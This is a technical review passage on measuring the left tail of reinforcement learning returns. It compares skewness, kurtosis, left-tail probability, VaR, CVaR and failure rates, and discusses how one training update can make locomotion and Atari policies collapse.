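### A measure based on quantiles

These problems come from cubing extreme values, and Cox mentions quantiles as an alternative. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments*, which deals with turning experts' estimates into distributions, uses a quantile-based skewness. Writing q(u) for the u-quantile, it is

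[q(u) + q(1 − u) − 2q(0.5)] / [q(u) − q(1 − u)],

for some chosen u between 0.5 and 1. With u = 0.75, the formula compares the distance from the median up to the upper quartile with the distance down to the lower quartile. The result is always between −1 and +1. It is negative when the lower distance is greater, and a few wild values hardly affect it.

That robustness is also the drawback here. For the rare-collapse policy, both quartiles and the median are 1,000, so the formula again divides zero by zero. Suppose instead that successful episodes earn anything from 990 to 1,010 with equal probability, while 1% of episodes still earn 0. The quartiles are then about 994.8 and 1,004.9, and the median is 999.9, halfway between them. The quantile-based skewness is therefore 0, the same as for a policy that never collapses, while the cubed version is −9.8.

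Choosing u = 0.9 does not help, because the 0.1-quantile still falls among the successful episodes. At u = 0.995 the lower quantile falls among the collapses, and the measure drops to −0.98. But an evaluator would have to suspect a failure rate of about 1% to choose that u, and it is easier to count the collapses than to collect enough rollouts to estimate the 0.005-quantile.

### Kurtosis and second clusters

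Kurtosis uses the fourth power in place of the cube:

kurtosis = E[(G − μ)⁴] / σ⁴.

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which some authors subtract to obtain "excess" kurtosis. The fourth power removes the sign of each deviation, so kurtosis is 98 for both the rare-collapse and the rare-windfall policy. For the even-spread policy it is 1, the lowest possible value. Kurtosis is never less than one plus the square of the skewness, and two-valued distributions such as these always equal that minimum. A distribution can also have high kurtosis without any skewness. The policy that earned 0, 1,000 or 2,000 has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 50.

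Researchers long disagreed about what kurtosis measures. Some read it as the sharpness of a distribution's peak, others as the weight of its tails, and Cox considered neither reading entirely safe. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that it gives almost no information about the peak and that its only unambiguous meaning is the tendency to produce outliers. Kurtosis is therefore an incomplete warning of a left tail, since the outliers may be unusually high returns. Jabs and colleagues, who penalise skewness and kurtosis in separate versions of their training method, see some use in suppressing both high and low outliers, because extremely good outcomes are also hard to learn from.

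Neither statistic shows whether bad returns thin out gradually below the typical value or form a separate cluster. A gradual tail suggests that the policy performs somewhat worse in some conditions, while a separate cluster suggests a distinct event. Rahn and colleagues found such events in simulated walkers. When they compared successful and failing rollouts from slightly different updates of the same policy, the two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. If falls happen at many different moments, their returns spread out instead of forming a tight cluster.

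Two more invented policies show how little the first three moments settle. Both have a mean of 900, a standard deviation of 100 and a skewness of −2:

- The trailing policy earns 1,000 minus a random shortfall, which follows an exponential distribution with an average of 100.
- The clustered policy earns about 941 in 85.4% of episodes and about 659 in the other 14.6%.

Returns below 700 occur in 5% of the trailing policy's episodes and in 14.6% of the clustered policy's. But returns below 500 occur in 0.7% of the trailing policy's episodes and in none of the clustered policy's.

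Combining skewness with kurtosis helps only partly in detecting two clusters. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) examined the bimodality coefficient, which for large samples is the squared skewness plus one, divided by the kurtosis. Values above 5/9 supposedly indicate two clusters. The coefficient wrongly classified a constructed set of 100 values with a single, strongly skewed cluster as having two. A similar set with a real second peak also passed the threshold, but its coefficient was lower because the extra peak reduced the skewness.

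Pfister and colleagues suggest also using the dip test, which measures the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. A cluster containing 1% of the outcomes widens that gap by at most 0.01, so the test can easily miss it in a small sample. A histogram is often more informative because it can show the cluster as a few stray bars at the far left.

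### Heavy tails in the strict sense

Rahn and colleagues describe negative skewness as a sign of a "heavy left tail", and many researchers use the phrase in this way. In probability theory it has a stricter meaning. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution. Formally, for every rate λ > 0, the ratio

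P(X > x) / e^(−λx)

must be unbounded as x grows. For a left tail, one applies the same test to −X. The trailing policy is just on the light side of the line, since its shortfall is itself exponential.

A return with a lower limit always fails this test, because the probability below the limit is zero, which is less than any exponential tail. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) states that every distribution on a bounded range is light-tailed. A return has a lower limit if the episode has a maximum number of steps and no step's reward can fall below some fixed value. The rare-collapse policy therefore has a light left tail in the strict sense, despite its skewness of −9.85 and kurtosis of 98.

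This is partly a matter of vocabulary. Nair and colleagues remark that people from five communities would probably give five definitions of "heavy-tailed". But the strict property matters in practice because a heavy-tailed distribution can have an infinite variance or even an infinite mean, and the corresponding sample statistics then don't converge to finite values. With bounded returns, the sample mean and standard deviation always converge to finite true values as the sample grows, and so does the skewness if the returns vary at all.

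A bounded return is light-tailed by definition, but it can take a very large number of runs for the bound to matter. In the betting game that Baumann and colleagues used to study non-ergodic rewards, wealth after 1,000 rounds cannot exceed about 10¹⁷⁶ times the starting amount, a limit far too high to be useful to someone with a million runs. A walking robot's returns run to a few thousand, so the limits are close enough to matter.

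### Heavy-tailed gradients

Another line of research uses "heavy-tailed" to describe training gradients. A gradient is the list of derivatives an algorithm uses to update each parameter. Gradients have no fixed upper limit, so they can be heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured the kurtosis of gradient sizes while PPO trained on eight MuJoCo tasks, and found that it rose during training. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience. At the first step, the extreme gradients came from extreme advantages, which are estimates of how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's average. The increase over training was mainly in the negative advantages. In later steps on the same batch, likelihood ratios also contributed to the extreme gradients. A likelihood ratio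 is an action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, so it can become very large when the action was improbable under the earlier policy.

Garg and colleagues give an example where the tail can be calculated. If both policies draw actions from normal distributions with the same mean, and the updated policy has the larger standard deviation, the ratio has a power-law tail with index σ₁²/(σ₁² − σ₂²), where σ₁ belongs to the updated policy. A 10% increase in the standard deviation gives an index of about 5.8, so the averages of the ratio's sixth and higher powers are infinite. Measurements from actual training are weaker evidence about whether the tail is strictly heavy, because a finite sample always has a finite kurtosis. Garg and colleagues call kurtosis a heuristic and note that estimating a tail index from data is notoriously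 hard.

Similarly, the more recent *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes unstable updates in PPO-style training to extreme likelihood ratios rather than typical ones. Outside reinforcement learning, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, model gradient noise in language-model training as possibly having infinite variance, and they report that experiments with GPT-2 fit their model.

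None of this implies a left tail in the returns. Garg and colleagues found that the heavy-tailedness of the discounted returns rose only slightly while that of the negative advantages rose sharply. Returns can also be strongly left-skewed without heavy-tailed shifts. In the earlier example of the robot's stride, the shifts are uniformly distributed, which is far from heavy-tailed, yet the post-update returns of the policy at θ = 0.91 have a skewness of −4.13. Conversely, a huge gradient may leave the return unchanged if every policy in that direction walks equally well.

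## Left-tail probability and conditional value at risk

Rahn and colleagues wanted a number for the left tail that was easier to read than skewness, so they introduced left-tail probability (LTP). It is the probability that a return is non-negative but below a set fraction α of the distribution's mode:

LTP_α(Y) = P[0 ≤ Y < α × mode(Y)].

With α set to one half, left-tail probability (LTP) is the share of returns below half the mode, the most common return. For the rare-collapse policy, the mode is 1,000 and 1% of returns are below 500, so its LTP is 1%. The rare-windfall policy has a mode of 980 and an LTP of zero. The even-spread policy has two equally common returns, but its LTP is zero whichever one is used as the mode.

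Unlike skewness, LTP improves when failures become rarer. On the task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a robot that usually succeeds has an LTP equal to its failure rate. Multiplying all returns by the same positive number leaves LTP unchanged, which makes it easier to compare policies whose returns differ greatly in size.

Rahn and colleagues measured the drop from the mode because the mean may not correspond to what a policy usually does. The mean also falls as failures become more common, which can hide them. Suppose a policy earns 1,000 when it succeeds and 400 when it fails, and LTP counts returns below half the mean. If the policy fails in 30% of episodes, the mean is 820, the threshold is 410, and every failure counts. If it fails in 40%, the mean is 760, the threshold is 380, and no failure counts. LTP would drop from 30% to zero as the policy got worse. If the threshold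 is half the mode instead, it stays at 500 and LTP rises from 30% to 40%.

### Where left-tail probability breaks down

A policy that earns 100 in every episode has an LTP of zero, even if other policies earn 1,000 on the same task. Rahn and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily poor policies can minimise LTP, because very low returns can't fall much further. They therefore used conditional value at risk instead when they tried to make policies more stable.

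LTP can also rise when a policy improves. Suppose a policy earns 900 in 99% of episodes and 480 in the rest. The threshold is half the mode, or 450, so LTP is zero. If further training raises the 900s to 1,000 and leaves the other returns at 480, the threshold rises to 500 and LTP becomes 1%.

The definition works only if the mode is a successful return. A policy that earns 0 in 60% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 40% has a mode of 0. No return can be both at least 0 and less than half of 0, so its LTP is zero. The 100-bin histogram instead puts the mode at 5, the midpoint of its first bin (0 to 10), so the threshold is 2.5 and the LTP is 60%. This value is more sensible, but it arises only because the bin's midpoint is above 0. If failed episodes earned 100 instead of 0, the histogram would also give an LTP of zero.

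This can happen even when most episodes succeed. Suppose 30% of episodes fail and earn exactly 100, while the other 70% earn anything from 800 to 1,200 with equal probability. The successes are spread over about 36 bins, each with roughly 2% of all episodes, so the fullest bin is the one with the failures and the LTP is again zero. When two clusters are about equally common, the result can depend on chance. If a policy earns 1,000 or 400 with nearly equal frequency, LTP is about 50% when the sample contains slightly more high returns and zero when it contains slightly more low ones. Atari returns can have such irregular shapes, and Rahn and colleagues found LTP less informative for Atari games than for walking robots.

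LTP also handles negative returns poorly. A policy that earns 1,000 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the rest has an LTP of zero because the definition excludes returns below 0. If the mode is negative, no return can meet the condition. Rahn and colleagues assumed positive returns for simplicity and noted that a few of their policies, which had negative returns, had no proper LTP. They suggested that the idea extends to any return with a lower bound. One way to extend it is to measure returns from the bound instead of zero, but the result then depends on the bound. The example policy has an LTP of 1% with a bound of −500 and zero with a bound of −1,500.

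Adding a constant to every return has the same effect. If each episode of the rare-collapse policy earned an extra 1,100 points, its returns would be 2,100 and 1,100, and its LTP would be zero. A designer makes this change by adding a fixed bonus per step to a task with fixed-length episodes.

Even on a well-behaved task, the cut-off at half the mode excludes many failures. If a Walker2D robot usually completes the 1,000-step episode at a steady speed, LTP counts a fall at step 400 but not one at step 600.

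### Value at risk

Reinforcement learning researchers have borrowed two measures of rare, large losses from banks. The simpler is value at risk (VaR). For returns, the VaR at level α is the α-quantile, the boundary of the worst fraction α of episodes. For costs, where high values are bad, it is the (1 − α)-quantile.

The 5% VaR of the rare-collapse policy is 1,000, the same as its return in a successful episode, because collapses make up only the worst 1%. The 0.5% VaR is 0, and the 1% VaR is ambiguous. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, distinguish the lower α-quantile, the smallest x for which P[Y ≤ x] is at least α, from the upper α-quantile, the smallest x for which it is greater than α. Here the lower 1% quantile is 0 and the upper one is 1,000. Running more episodes does not resolve the ambiguity, because the usual sample estimate keeps switching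 between the two values however large the sample becomes.

VaR also doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the boundary are. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two robot controllers. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has the same probabilities, but its costs are 1.99 instead of 2 and 10 billion instead of 3. At a level of 30%, the VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR would choose the second despite the 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion.

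### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For returns, Acerbi and Tasche show that this equals the average of all the quantiles up to α. Writing q(u) for the u-quantile,

CVaR_α(Y) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du.

The worst 5% of the rare-collapse policy's episodes consist of the 1% that earn 0 and another 4% that earn 1,000. Its 5% CVaR is therefore

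(0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 1,000) / 0.05 = 800.

The 5% CVaR is 890.5 for the even-spread policy and 980 for the rare-windfall policy, because every episode in each policy's worst 5% earns that amount. In the VaR example, the 30% CVaR of the cost is about 2.67 for the first controller and 6.7 billion for the second.

Many papers use a shorter formula. Chan and colleagues, who recommend CVaR as a complement to the interquartile range, define it as

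E[Y | Y ≤ VaR_α(Y)],

the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile. The two formulas agree when returns vary continuously, but they can differ when many episodes earn exactly the same return. The 5% quantile of the rare-collapse policy is 1,000, and every return is at or below 1,000. The shorter formula therefore averages all the episodes and gives 990, which is just the mean. Acerbi and Tasche avoid this by including only as many of the tied returns as are needed to make up the fraction α. Tasks with a success-or-failure reward or a maximum score can easily produce such ties.

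An evaluator with 100 rollouts can estimate the 5% CVaR by averaging the five lowest returns. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average of the lowest 5% converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows, even where the estimate of VaR does not converge.

Published values follow several conventions. Acerbi and Tasche report expected shortfall as a loss, with the sign reversed, so the rare-collapse policy's 5% value would be −800. If the cost of an episode is its shortfall below 1,000, the same policy has a 5% CVaR of 200, and lower is better. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) uses level 0 for the ordinary mean and higher levels for averages over only the worse outcomes, so its level of 0.95 corresponds to an α of 5% here. On tasks with a separate cost signal, such as those in Safety-Gymnasium, the CVaR of the cost is a different quantity from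 the CVaR of the return, and the episodes with the highest cost may not be those with the lowest return.

### Consistency conditions for risk measures

Majumdar and Pavone propose six conditions that any sensible measure of a robot's risk should meet. CVaR meets all of them, as do the mean and the worst case. One condition is monotonicity, which requires that a controller whose cost is never higher than another's must not count as riskier. Adding the variance to the mean cost, a popular way to penalise risk, violates this condition. In their example, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely circumstances, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same circumstances. The first never has the higher cost, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against about 3.44 for the second. LTP also violates monotonicity, since raising the successful returns from 900 to 1,000 made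 the LTP worse.

VaR is monotonic but not subadditive, which means that the risk of running two robots together can exceed the sum of their separate risks. For example, suppose two robots follow the rare-collapse policy but never collapse in the same episode. At a level of 1.5%, each has a VaR of 1,000, for a sum of 2,000. Their combined return is 1,000 in 2% of episodes, so their combined VaR is only 1,000. By this measure, the pair looks worse than the two robots do separately, although one always succeeds when the other fails. The 1.5% CVaR is about 333 for each robot, for a sum of about 667, but it is 1,000 for the pair, which correctly reflects the benefit of having two.

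In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. Subadditivity matters less for evaluating a single walking robot. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether it has a clear meaning for low-level control tasks, in which the parts of the cost cannot occur separately. For such tasks, VaR's more serious defect is that it does not depend on how large the worst losses are.

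### How the level changes the ranking

CVaR depends strongly on α. For the rare-collapse policy, it is 0 for any α up to 1% and 1,000 − 10/α above that.

| Level α | Rare-collapse | Even-spread | Rare-windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 890.5 | 980 |
| 1% | 0 | 890.5 | 980 |
| 2% | 500 | 890.5 | 980 |
| 5% | 800 | 890.5 | 980 |
| 10% | 900 | 890.5 | 980 |
| 50% | 980 | 890.5 | 980 |
| 100% (the mean) | 990 | 990 | 990 |

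At the 5% level, the rare-collapse policy has the lowest CVaR of the three. At 10%, its CVaR is higher than the even-spread policy's, because the average now includes nine successful episodes for every collapse. The order changes at about 9.1%. An evaluator choosing between these two policies by their 10% CVaR would pick the rare-collapse policy.

A very small α can make CVaR insensitive to how often a policy collapses. At α = 1%, a policy that collapses to 0 in 1% of episodes and one that does so in half of them both have a CVaR of 0. A larger α or a count of the collapses would distinguish them.

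One CVaR value can also correspond to quite different tails. A 5% CVaR of 800 could come from a policy that earns 0 in 1% of episodes and 1,000 otherwise, from one that earns 750 in 4% and 1,000 otherwise, or from one that always earns 800. A policy that always earns 700 has a lower CVaR than any of these, even though it never collapses. CVaR thus depends on both the overall level of returns and the depth of the tail. This helps when choosing a policy, because it prevents a uniformly poor policy from ranking first, which LTP can allow. But it also means that a low CVaR does not prove that the left tail is long.

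### Failure probability

The most direct measure is the probability of a failure that the evaluator has defined in advance, such as a return below a fixed threshold of 500. By that standard, the policy that always earns 100 fails in every episode, and the one that earns 0 in 60% of episodes fails in 60%. Both had an LTP of zero because LTP's threshold depends on the policy's own returns. A fixed threshold also works when returns are negative or form multiple clusters.

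As *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* points out, failure probability is an ordinary mean, taken over episodes scored 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator chooses a return threshold and finds the probability of earning less, whereas VaR starts from a chosen probability and finds the corresponding return. Requiring that at most 1% of episodes earn less than 500 is therefore equivalent to requiring that the upper 1% quantile be at least 500.

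The event can be defined without using the return. A fall near the end of a Walker2D episode barely affects CVaR and does not count towards LTP, but someone who records falls directly will count it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes estimating failure probability as important for acceptance and certification, where regulators usually care about specific events such as collisions.

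The threshold for failure is hard to choose. If it is 950 instead of 500, the even-spread policy fails in half of its episodes, while the rare-collapse policy still fails in only 1%. If it is 985, the rare-windfall policy fails in 99%. A threshold chosen for one task also does not carry over to a task with a different reward scale, whereas LTP adjusts automatically.

Majumdar and Pavone note that limits on the probability of a cost exceeding a threshold suit yes-or-no events but do not account for how far the cost exceeds the threshold. An agent can also keep its failure probability low by doing very little. In their example, a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.

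### Disagreement between measures in network defence

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) reports both CVaR and a failure rate for the same methods. The task is CAGE Challenge 4, a simulation in which five agents defend a company's computer network against a scripted attacker for 500 steps. All reported returns are negative, so LTP would not be useful. CVaR is the average return of the worst 10% of episodes. An episode is "catastrophic" if its mean alert level exceeds 8, which Silva takes as a sign that the attacker has compromised several machines in a coordinated way.

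Most of the methods below are versions of MAPPO, a form of PPO for several agents in which the critic uses all the agents' observations during training. They differ in the kind of network that processes the observations. IPPO trains each agent independently. Constrained MAPPO adds penalties for disruptive actions, such as taking a machine offline to restore it, and blocks such actions once the agents have used up a fixed allowance. The "Sleep" policy does nothing.

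| Method | Episodes | Mean return | 10% CVaR | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, graph attention network | 600 | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% |
| MAPPO, simpler graph network | 100 | −4,387 | −6,108 | 1.0% |
| MAPPO, ordinary network | 200 | −3,937 | −6,226 | 1.5% |
| IPPO | 600 | −4,254 | −6,299 | 1.2% |
| Constrained MAPPO, graph attention network | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% |
| Sleep | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% |

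MAPPO with graph attention had the best CVaR of any method in the study, but three other versions of MAPPO and IPPO in this table had lower rates of catastrophe. Constrained MAPPO had no catastrophic episodes but a far worse CVaR. Its mean return was lower than the average of the worst tenth of episodes under MAPPO with graph attention, so its poor CVaR reflects low returns in general and is little evidence of sudden collapses.

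Some of these differences rest on very few events. The 1.0% for the simpler graph network comes from one episode in 100. The comparison with IPPO is firmer, with 21 catastrophic episodes against seven in 600 episodes each. In a further 600 episodes from longer runs, MAPPO with graph attention had a catastrophe rate of 6.3% and the constrained version again had none. The episode counts match the length of training, so the figures seem to include episodes from agents that were still learning, which would make them weaker evidence about any one finished policy.

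The definition of catastrophe is also open to question. A defence that does nothing had no catastrophic episodes, while one that acted at random had them in 10.7% of episodes and still earned a higher mean return. Either inaction is surprisingly safe in this simulation or the alert level is a poor guide to damage. Failure rates also depend on which event counts as a failure. Silva tracked a second kind, in which the agents restore machines more than 50 times in an episode. MAPPO with graph attention, which had the best CVaR, had catastrophes in 3.5% of episodes but exceeded the restore limit in all of them. The constrained version exceeded that limit in 0.3% of episodes.

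The table below compares the measures of the left tail, including skewness.

| Measure | What the evaluator must supply | What it reflects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness | Nothing beyond the returns | The direction of extreme returns, and their size relative to the usual spread | The absolute depth of failures; it can become more negative as failures become rarer |
| LTP | A fraction of the mode, usually half; non-negative returns with one clear mode | How often a policy loses most of its usual return | Smaller losses, negative returns, and failure that is itself the usual result |
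| VaR | A level α | The return at the boundary of the worst fraction α | Failures rarer than α, and the depth of any return beyond the boundary |
| CVaR | A level α | The average return in the worst fraction α | Whether a low value comes from rare collapses or generally low returns; successes dilute failures much rarer than α |
| Failure probability | A definition of failure for each task | How often that event occurs | The severity of failures, and the quality of all other episodes |

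## How returns change after one more training update, in locomotion and Atari

Most of the evidence on post-update returns comes from Rahn and colleagues, who trained TD3, SAC and PPO on simulated robots and tested what one more update would do to each saved policy. For every task, they used 20 random seeds per algorithm and saved ten checkpoints per run, for a total of 600 policies. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, applied one independent random update to each copy, and ran it once for up to 1,000 steps, which produced 600,000 rollouts per task.

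The main results cover four Brax tasks: the four-legged Ant, the running HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. Further experiments repeat the measurement with TD3 and SAC on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and with PPO on four Atari games.

The size of one update differs between algorithms. TD3 and SAC had a learning rate of 0.0003, while PPO's was 0.0026, nearly nine times as high. All three used the Adam optimiser, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate or less in each step, so a PPO update can change a policy's parameters much more than a TD3 update can. The results therefore show how fragile each policy is to its own algorithm's updates, but they are weaker evidence about which algorithm finds more robust policies.

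### Similar means, different tails

On all four Brax tasks, policies with similar mean returns differed widely in standard deviation, skewness and left-tail probability (LTP). Many policies lost more than half of their usual return after some updates, and the most fragile ones did so after roughly 10% of updates.

Jabs and colleagues also measured this spread for PPO on the same four tasks, using separate code, so it is not specific to one implementation. Averaged over ten training runs, the standard deviation of the post-update returns was 106 on Ant, 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2D.

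The table compares the benchmarks that Rahn and colleagues used. The ranges are approximate because they are the outermost axis labels on their plots.

| Task | Algorithms | Mean return | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (Brax) | PPO, TD3, SAC | −2,000 to 6,000 | 0 to 1,500 | −20 to 0 |
| HalfCheetah (Brax) | PPO, TD3, SAC | 0 to 6,000 | 0 to 2,000 | −10 to 0 |
| Hopper (Brax) | PPO, TD3, SAC | 0 to 3,000 | 0 to 1,000 | −50 to 50 |
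| Walker2D (Brax) | PPO, TD3, SAC | 0 to 4,000 | 0 to 1,000 | −60 to 0 |
| Quadruped-walk (Control Suite) | TD3, SAC | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 400 | −30 to 0 |
| Quadruped-run (Control Suite) | TD3, SAC | 0 to 800 | 0 to 200 | −30 to 10 |
| Humanoid-stand (Control Suite) | TD3, SAC | 0 to 800 | 0 to 150 | −10 to 20 |
| Humanoid-walk (Control Suite) | TD3, SAC | 0 to 600 | 0 to 150 | 0 to 20 |
| Humanoid-run (Control Suite) | TD3, SAC | 0 to 175 | 0 to 40 | −10 to 30 |
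| Q*bert (Atari) | PPO | 250 to 1,500 | 0 to 400 | not plotted |
| Breakout (Atari) | PPO | 100 to 400 | 50 to 200 | not plotted |
| Ms. Pac-Man (Atari) | PPO | 0 to 1,500 | 0 to 200 | not plotted |
| Seaquest (Atari) | PPO | 0 to 400 | 0 to 150 | not plotted |

Skewness is mostly negative on Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and the quadruped tasks, but in the plots for the three humanoid tasks, the skewness axes extend to 20 or 30. A humanoid body is hard to control, and the policies for humanoid-run earned less than 200 out of a possible 1,000.

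The sign of the skewness plausibly reflects, in part, how competent the policy is. When a policy usually succeeds, its unusual returns are low ones, and when it usually fails, they are high ones. In a task where each attempt either succeeds or fails, a skewness of 20 corresponds to one success in about 400 attempts. If so, the positive values on humanoid-run come from policies that hardly ever run, and an average skewness per task would make these policies look safer than the competent walkers. Rahn and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and humanoid-stand fits it less well because some of its policies earned about 800, though the high skewness there could come from early checkpoints.

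The Atari experiments used five PPO runs of 10 million steps per game and tested ten checkpoints from each run. Scores after a single update usually varied widely relative to their mean. On Breakout, for example, the standard deviations ran from about 50 to 200 and the means from about 100 to 400. The distributions had varied shapes that LTP described poorly. The published Atari plots give only means, standard deviations and a few example histograms, so the size of the left tail can't be compared between Atari and locomotion from these data. If the emulator was still repeating actions at random, part of the Atari spread may come from randomness in the games rather than from the updates.

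### More than 1,000 updates per policy?

The plots for Hopper and Walker2D do not fit the stated sample of 1,000 updates. Cox describes a limit on skewness that depends on sample size, and for 1,000 values the limit is 31.6 in absolute value. The Hopper axis runs from −50 to 50, and the Walker2D axis goes down to −60. A skewness of 50 requires about 2,500 values, and a skewness of −60 requires about 3,600. Rahn and colleagues averaged each statistic over bootstrap resamples (samples drawn with replacement from the original returns), but this can't explain the excess, because each resample is the same size as the original sample and has the same limit.

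The LTP axes support the same conclusion. The smallest non-zero LTP that 1,000 updates can give is 0.1%, but the axes for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D go down to 0.01%, or one update in 10,000. Rahn and colleagues used 10,000 updates for a close-up of two Hopper policies, so they probably used 10,000 for these three tasks as well. The plots for Ant and the Control Suite are consistent with 1,000.

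The conclusions about LTP and standard deviation still hold, since a larger sample only makes the estimates more precise. But skewness values from Walker2D and Ant may then have different limits (about 100 and 31.6), so comparing them would be a mistake. Comparisons between policies on the same task are safer.

### How one update makes a robot fall

A low return after an update could mean that the robot walks worse throughout the episode, or that it walks as well as before until something goes wrong. To find out which, Rahn and colleagues picked ten TD3 policies with an LTP above zero for each task. They then chose two updated copies of each policy, a success with a return within 10% of the mean and a failure with a return below half the mode.

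They then plotted the failing copy's running total of reward against the successful copy's. The line follows the diagonal while both collect reward at the same rate, and turns horizontal if the failing copy stops collecting. Nearly all the lines started on the diagonal, and many then turned horizontal abruptly, which means the failing copy had kept up until it made a misstep.

In Walker2D, the fall ended the episode. HalfCheetah episodes continue after a fall, so the robot got stuck in a position that earned almost no reward. Sometimes it recovered and again earned rewards at the same rate as its successful counterpart. In other cases, the failing robot earned negative rewards after the misstep.

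So the depth of the tail depends largely on when the agent missteps. If falls were equally likely at any time, an LTP of 10% on Walker2D would mean a fall rate of around 20%, because LTP doesn't count late falls. The comparison also includes only failures that lost more than half the usual return, so milder losses could still come from a slower gait.

All these rollouts began from one fixed starting position, which might have been unusually sensitive to policy updates. Rahn and colleagues therefore measured LTP from other states that the agent had visited during training, using three TD3 runs each on Ant and Walker2D. The tails were still long, and they did not vary clearly with when in training the agent had visited the state.

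The critic's estimates are of limited use in predicting these collapses. Jabs and colleagues sampled 10,000 updates from PPO's final checkpoint on each task and compared the resulting returns with the critic's estimates. The correlation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, 0.50 on Hopper, 0.49 on Ant and only 0.20 on Walker2D. They propose that poor agreement between the critic and the returns causes unstable updates, but four tasks are too few to settle this. Walker2D fits the explanation, with the lowest correlation and the widest spread of returns, but Ant had a middling correlation and the narrowest spread.

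### Why small changes grow

A single update changes each action only slightly, but the differences may build up because each action affects the next observation, which affects the next action. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) works out when this buildup makes the return an irregular function of the policy's parameters.

They use the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, which measures how fast two nearly identical trajectories move apart. If they start a small distance δ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

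δ × e^(λt).

With λ = 0.05, the gap doubles about every 14 steps until it is as large as the system allows. Discounting works in the opposite direction, because it reduces the weight of step t by a factor γ^t. If λ is smaller than −log γ, discounting wins and a small change in the parameters has a proportionally small effect on the return. If λ is larger, Wang and colleagues can guarantee only that

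|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C × ‖θ′ − θ‖^p, with p = −log γ / λ,

where J is the discounted total cost (they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards) and C is a constant. At γ = 0.99, the threshold for λ is only about 0.01, or a gap that grows by 1% per step.

An exponent p below 1 means that shrinking a change reduces its effect less than proportionally. In one of the paper's examples, the state is a number between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies it by θ, clips the result to that range, and incurs a penalty equal to the distance from zero. A system that starts at exactly 0 stays there and incurs no penalty. With θ = 1.05 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, a system that starts at 0.001 reaches the limit after about 142 steps, with a total penalty of about 30. Starting at 0.000001 delays this to about 283 steps, but the total is still about 7. Making the initial error 1,000 times smaller therefore reduces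 the total penalty only by a factor of about four.

When p is below 1, the graph of the return can be a fractal, jagged at every magnification, and then it has no gradient for the algorithm to follow. The inequality describes the worst case, though. For example, if a task's cost is the same everywhere, the graph is flat no matter how chaotic the motion is.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on three systems. They added random noise of standard deviation σ to the parameters and measured how the variance of J changed with σ. For a smooth function, the variance is proportional to σ², so a log-log plot has a slope of 2. The slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum. The acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, had an estimated exponent p of 0.43, and Hopper's slope was also far below 2. For Hopper, the cost along the gradient was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8, visibly irregular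 at 0.9 and jagged at 0.99.

These policies were random and untrained, with Hopper's initial weights drawn from a very wide distribution, so the test does not show that a trained gait is chaotic. The theorem also concerns episodes of unlimited length. Wang and colleagues note that with a finite number of steps and smooth physics, the return is always a smooth function of the parameters. But this smoothness may be of little practical use. If a gap grows by a factor of e^0.05 per step for 1,000 steps, it grows in theory by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, and the return looks smooth only over a region far smaller than any training update. Walker2D also ends the episode once the robot counts as fallen, which adds real jumps in the return.

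Rahn and colleagues plotted the returns around a trained SAC policy for Hopper along two update directions, then magnified the plot twice. The smaller regions looked about as rough as the original. This fits the fractal account, though the evidence comes from the neighbourhood of a single policy.

### Moving between fragile and stable policies

If the return is so irregular, one might expect fragile and stable policies to lie in separate regions with nothing but bad policies in between. Rahn and colleagues tested this by mixing the parameters of two policies:

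θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂,

with α moving from 0 to 1. They chose pairs of TD3 policies with similar mean returns but different post-update spreads, and ran the mixtures.

Between policies from different training runs, the return usually collapsed along the path between their parameters. This is unsurprising, since two networks can produce similar gaits with quite different parameters, and their average may not be able to walk. But between two checkpoints of the same run, the return stayed high along the whole path, even when at least 100,000 training steps separated them, and its jaggedness rose or fell steadily.

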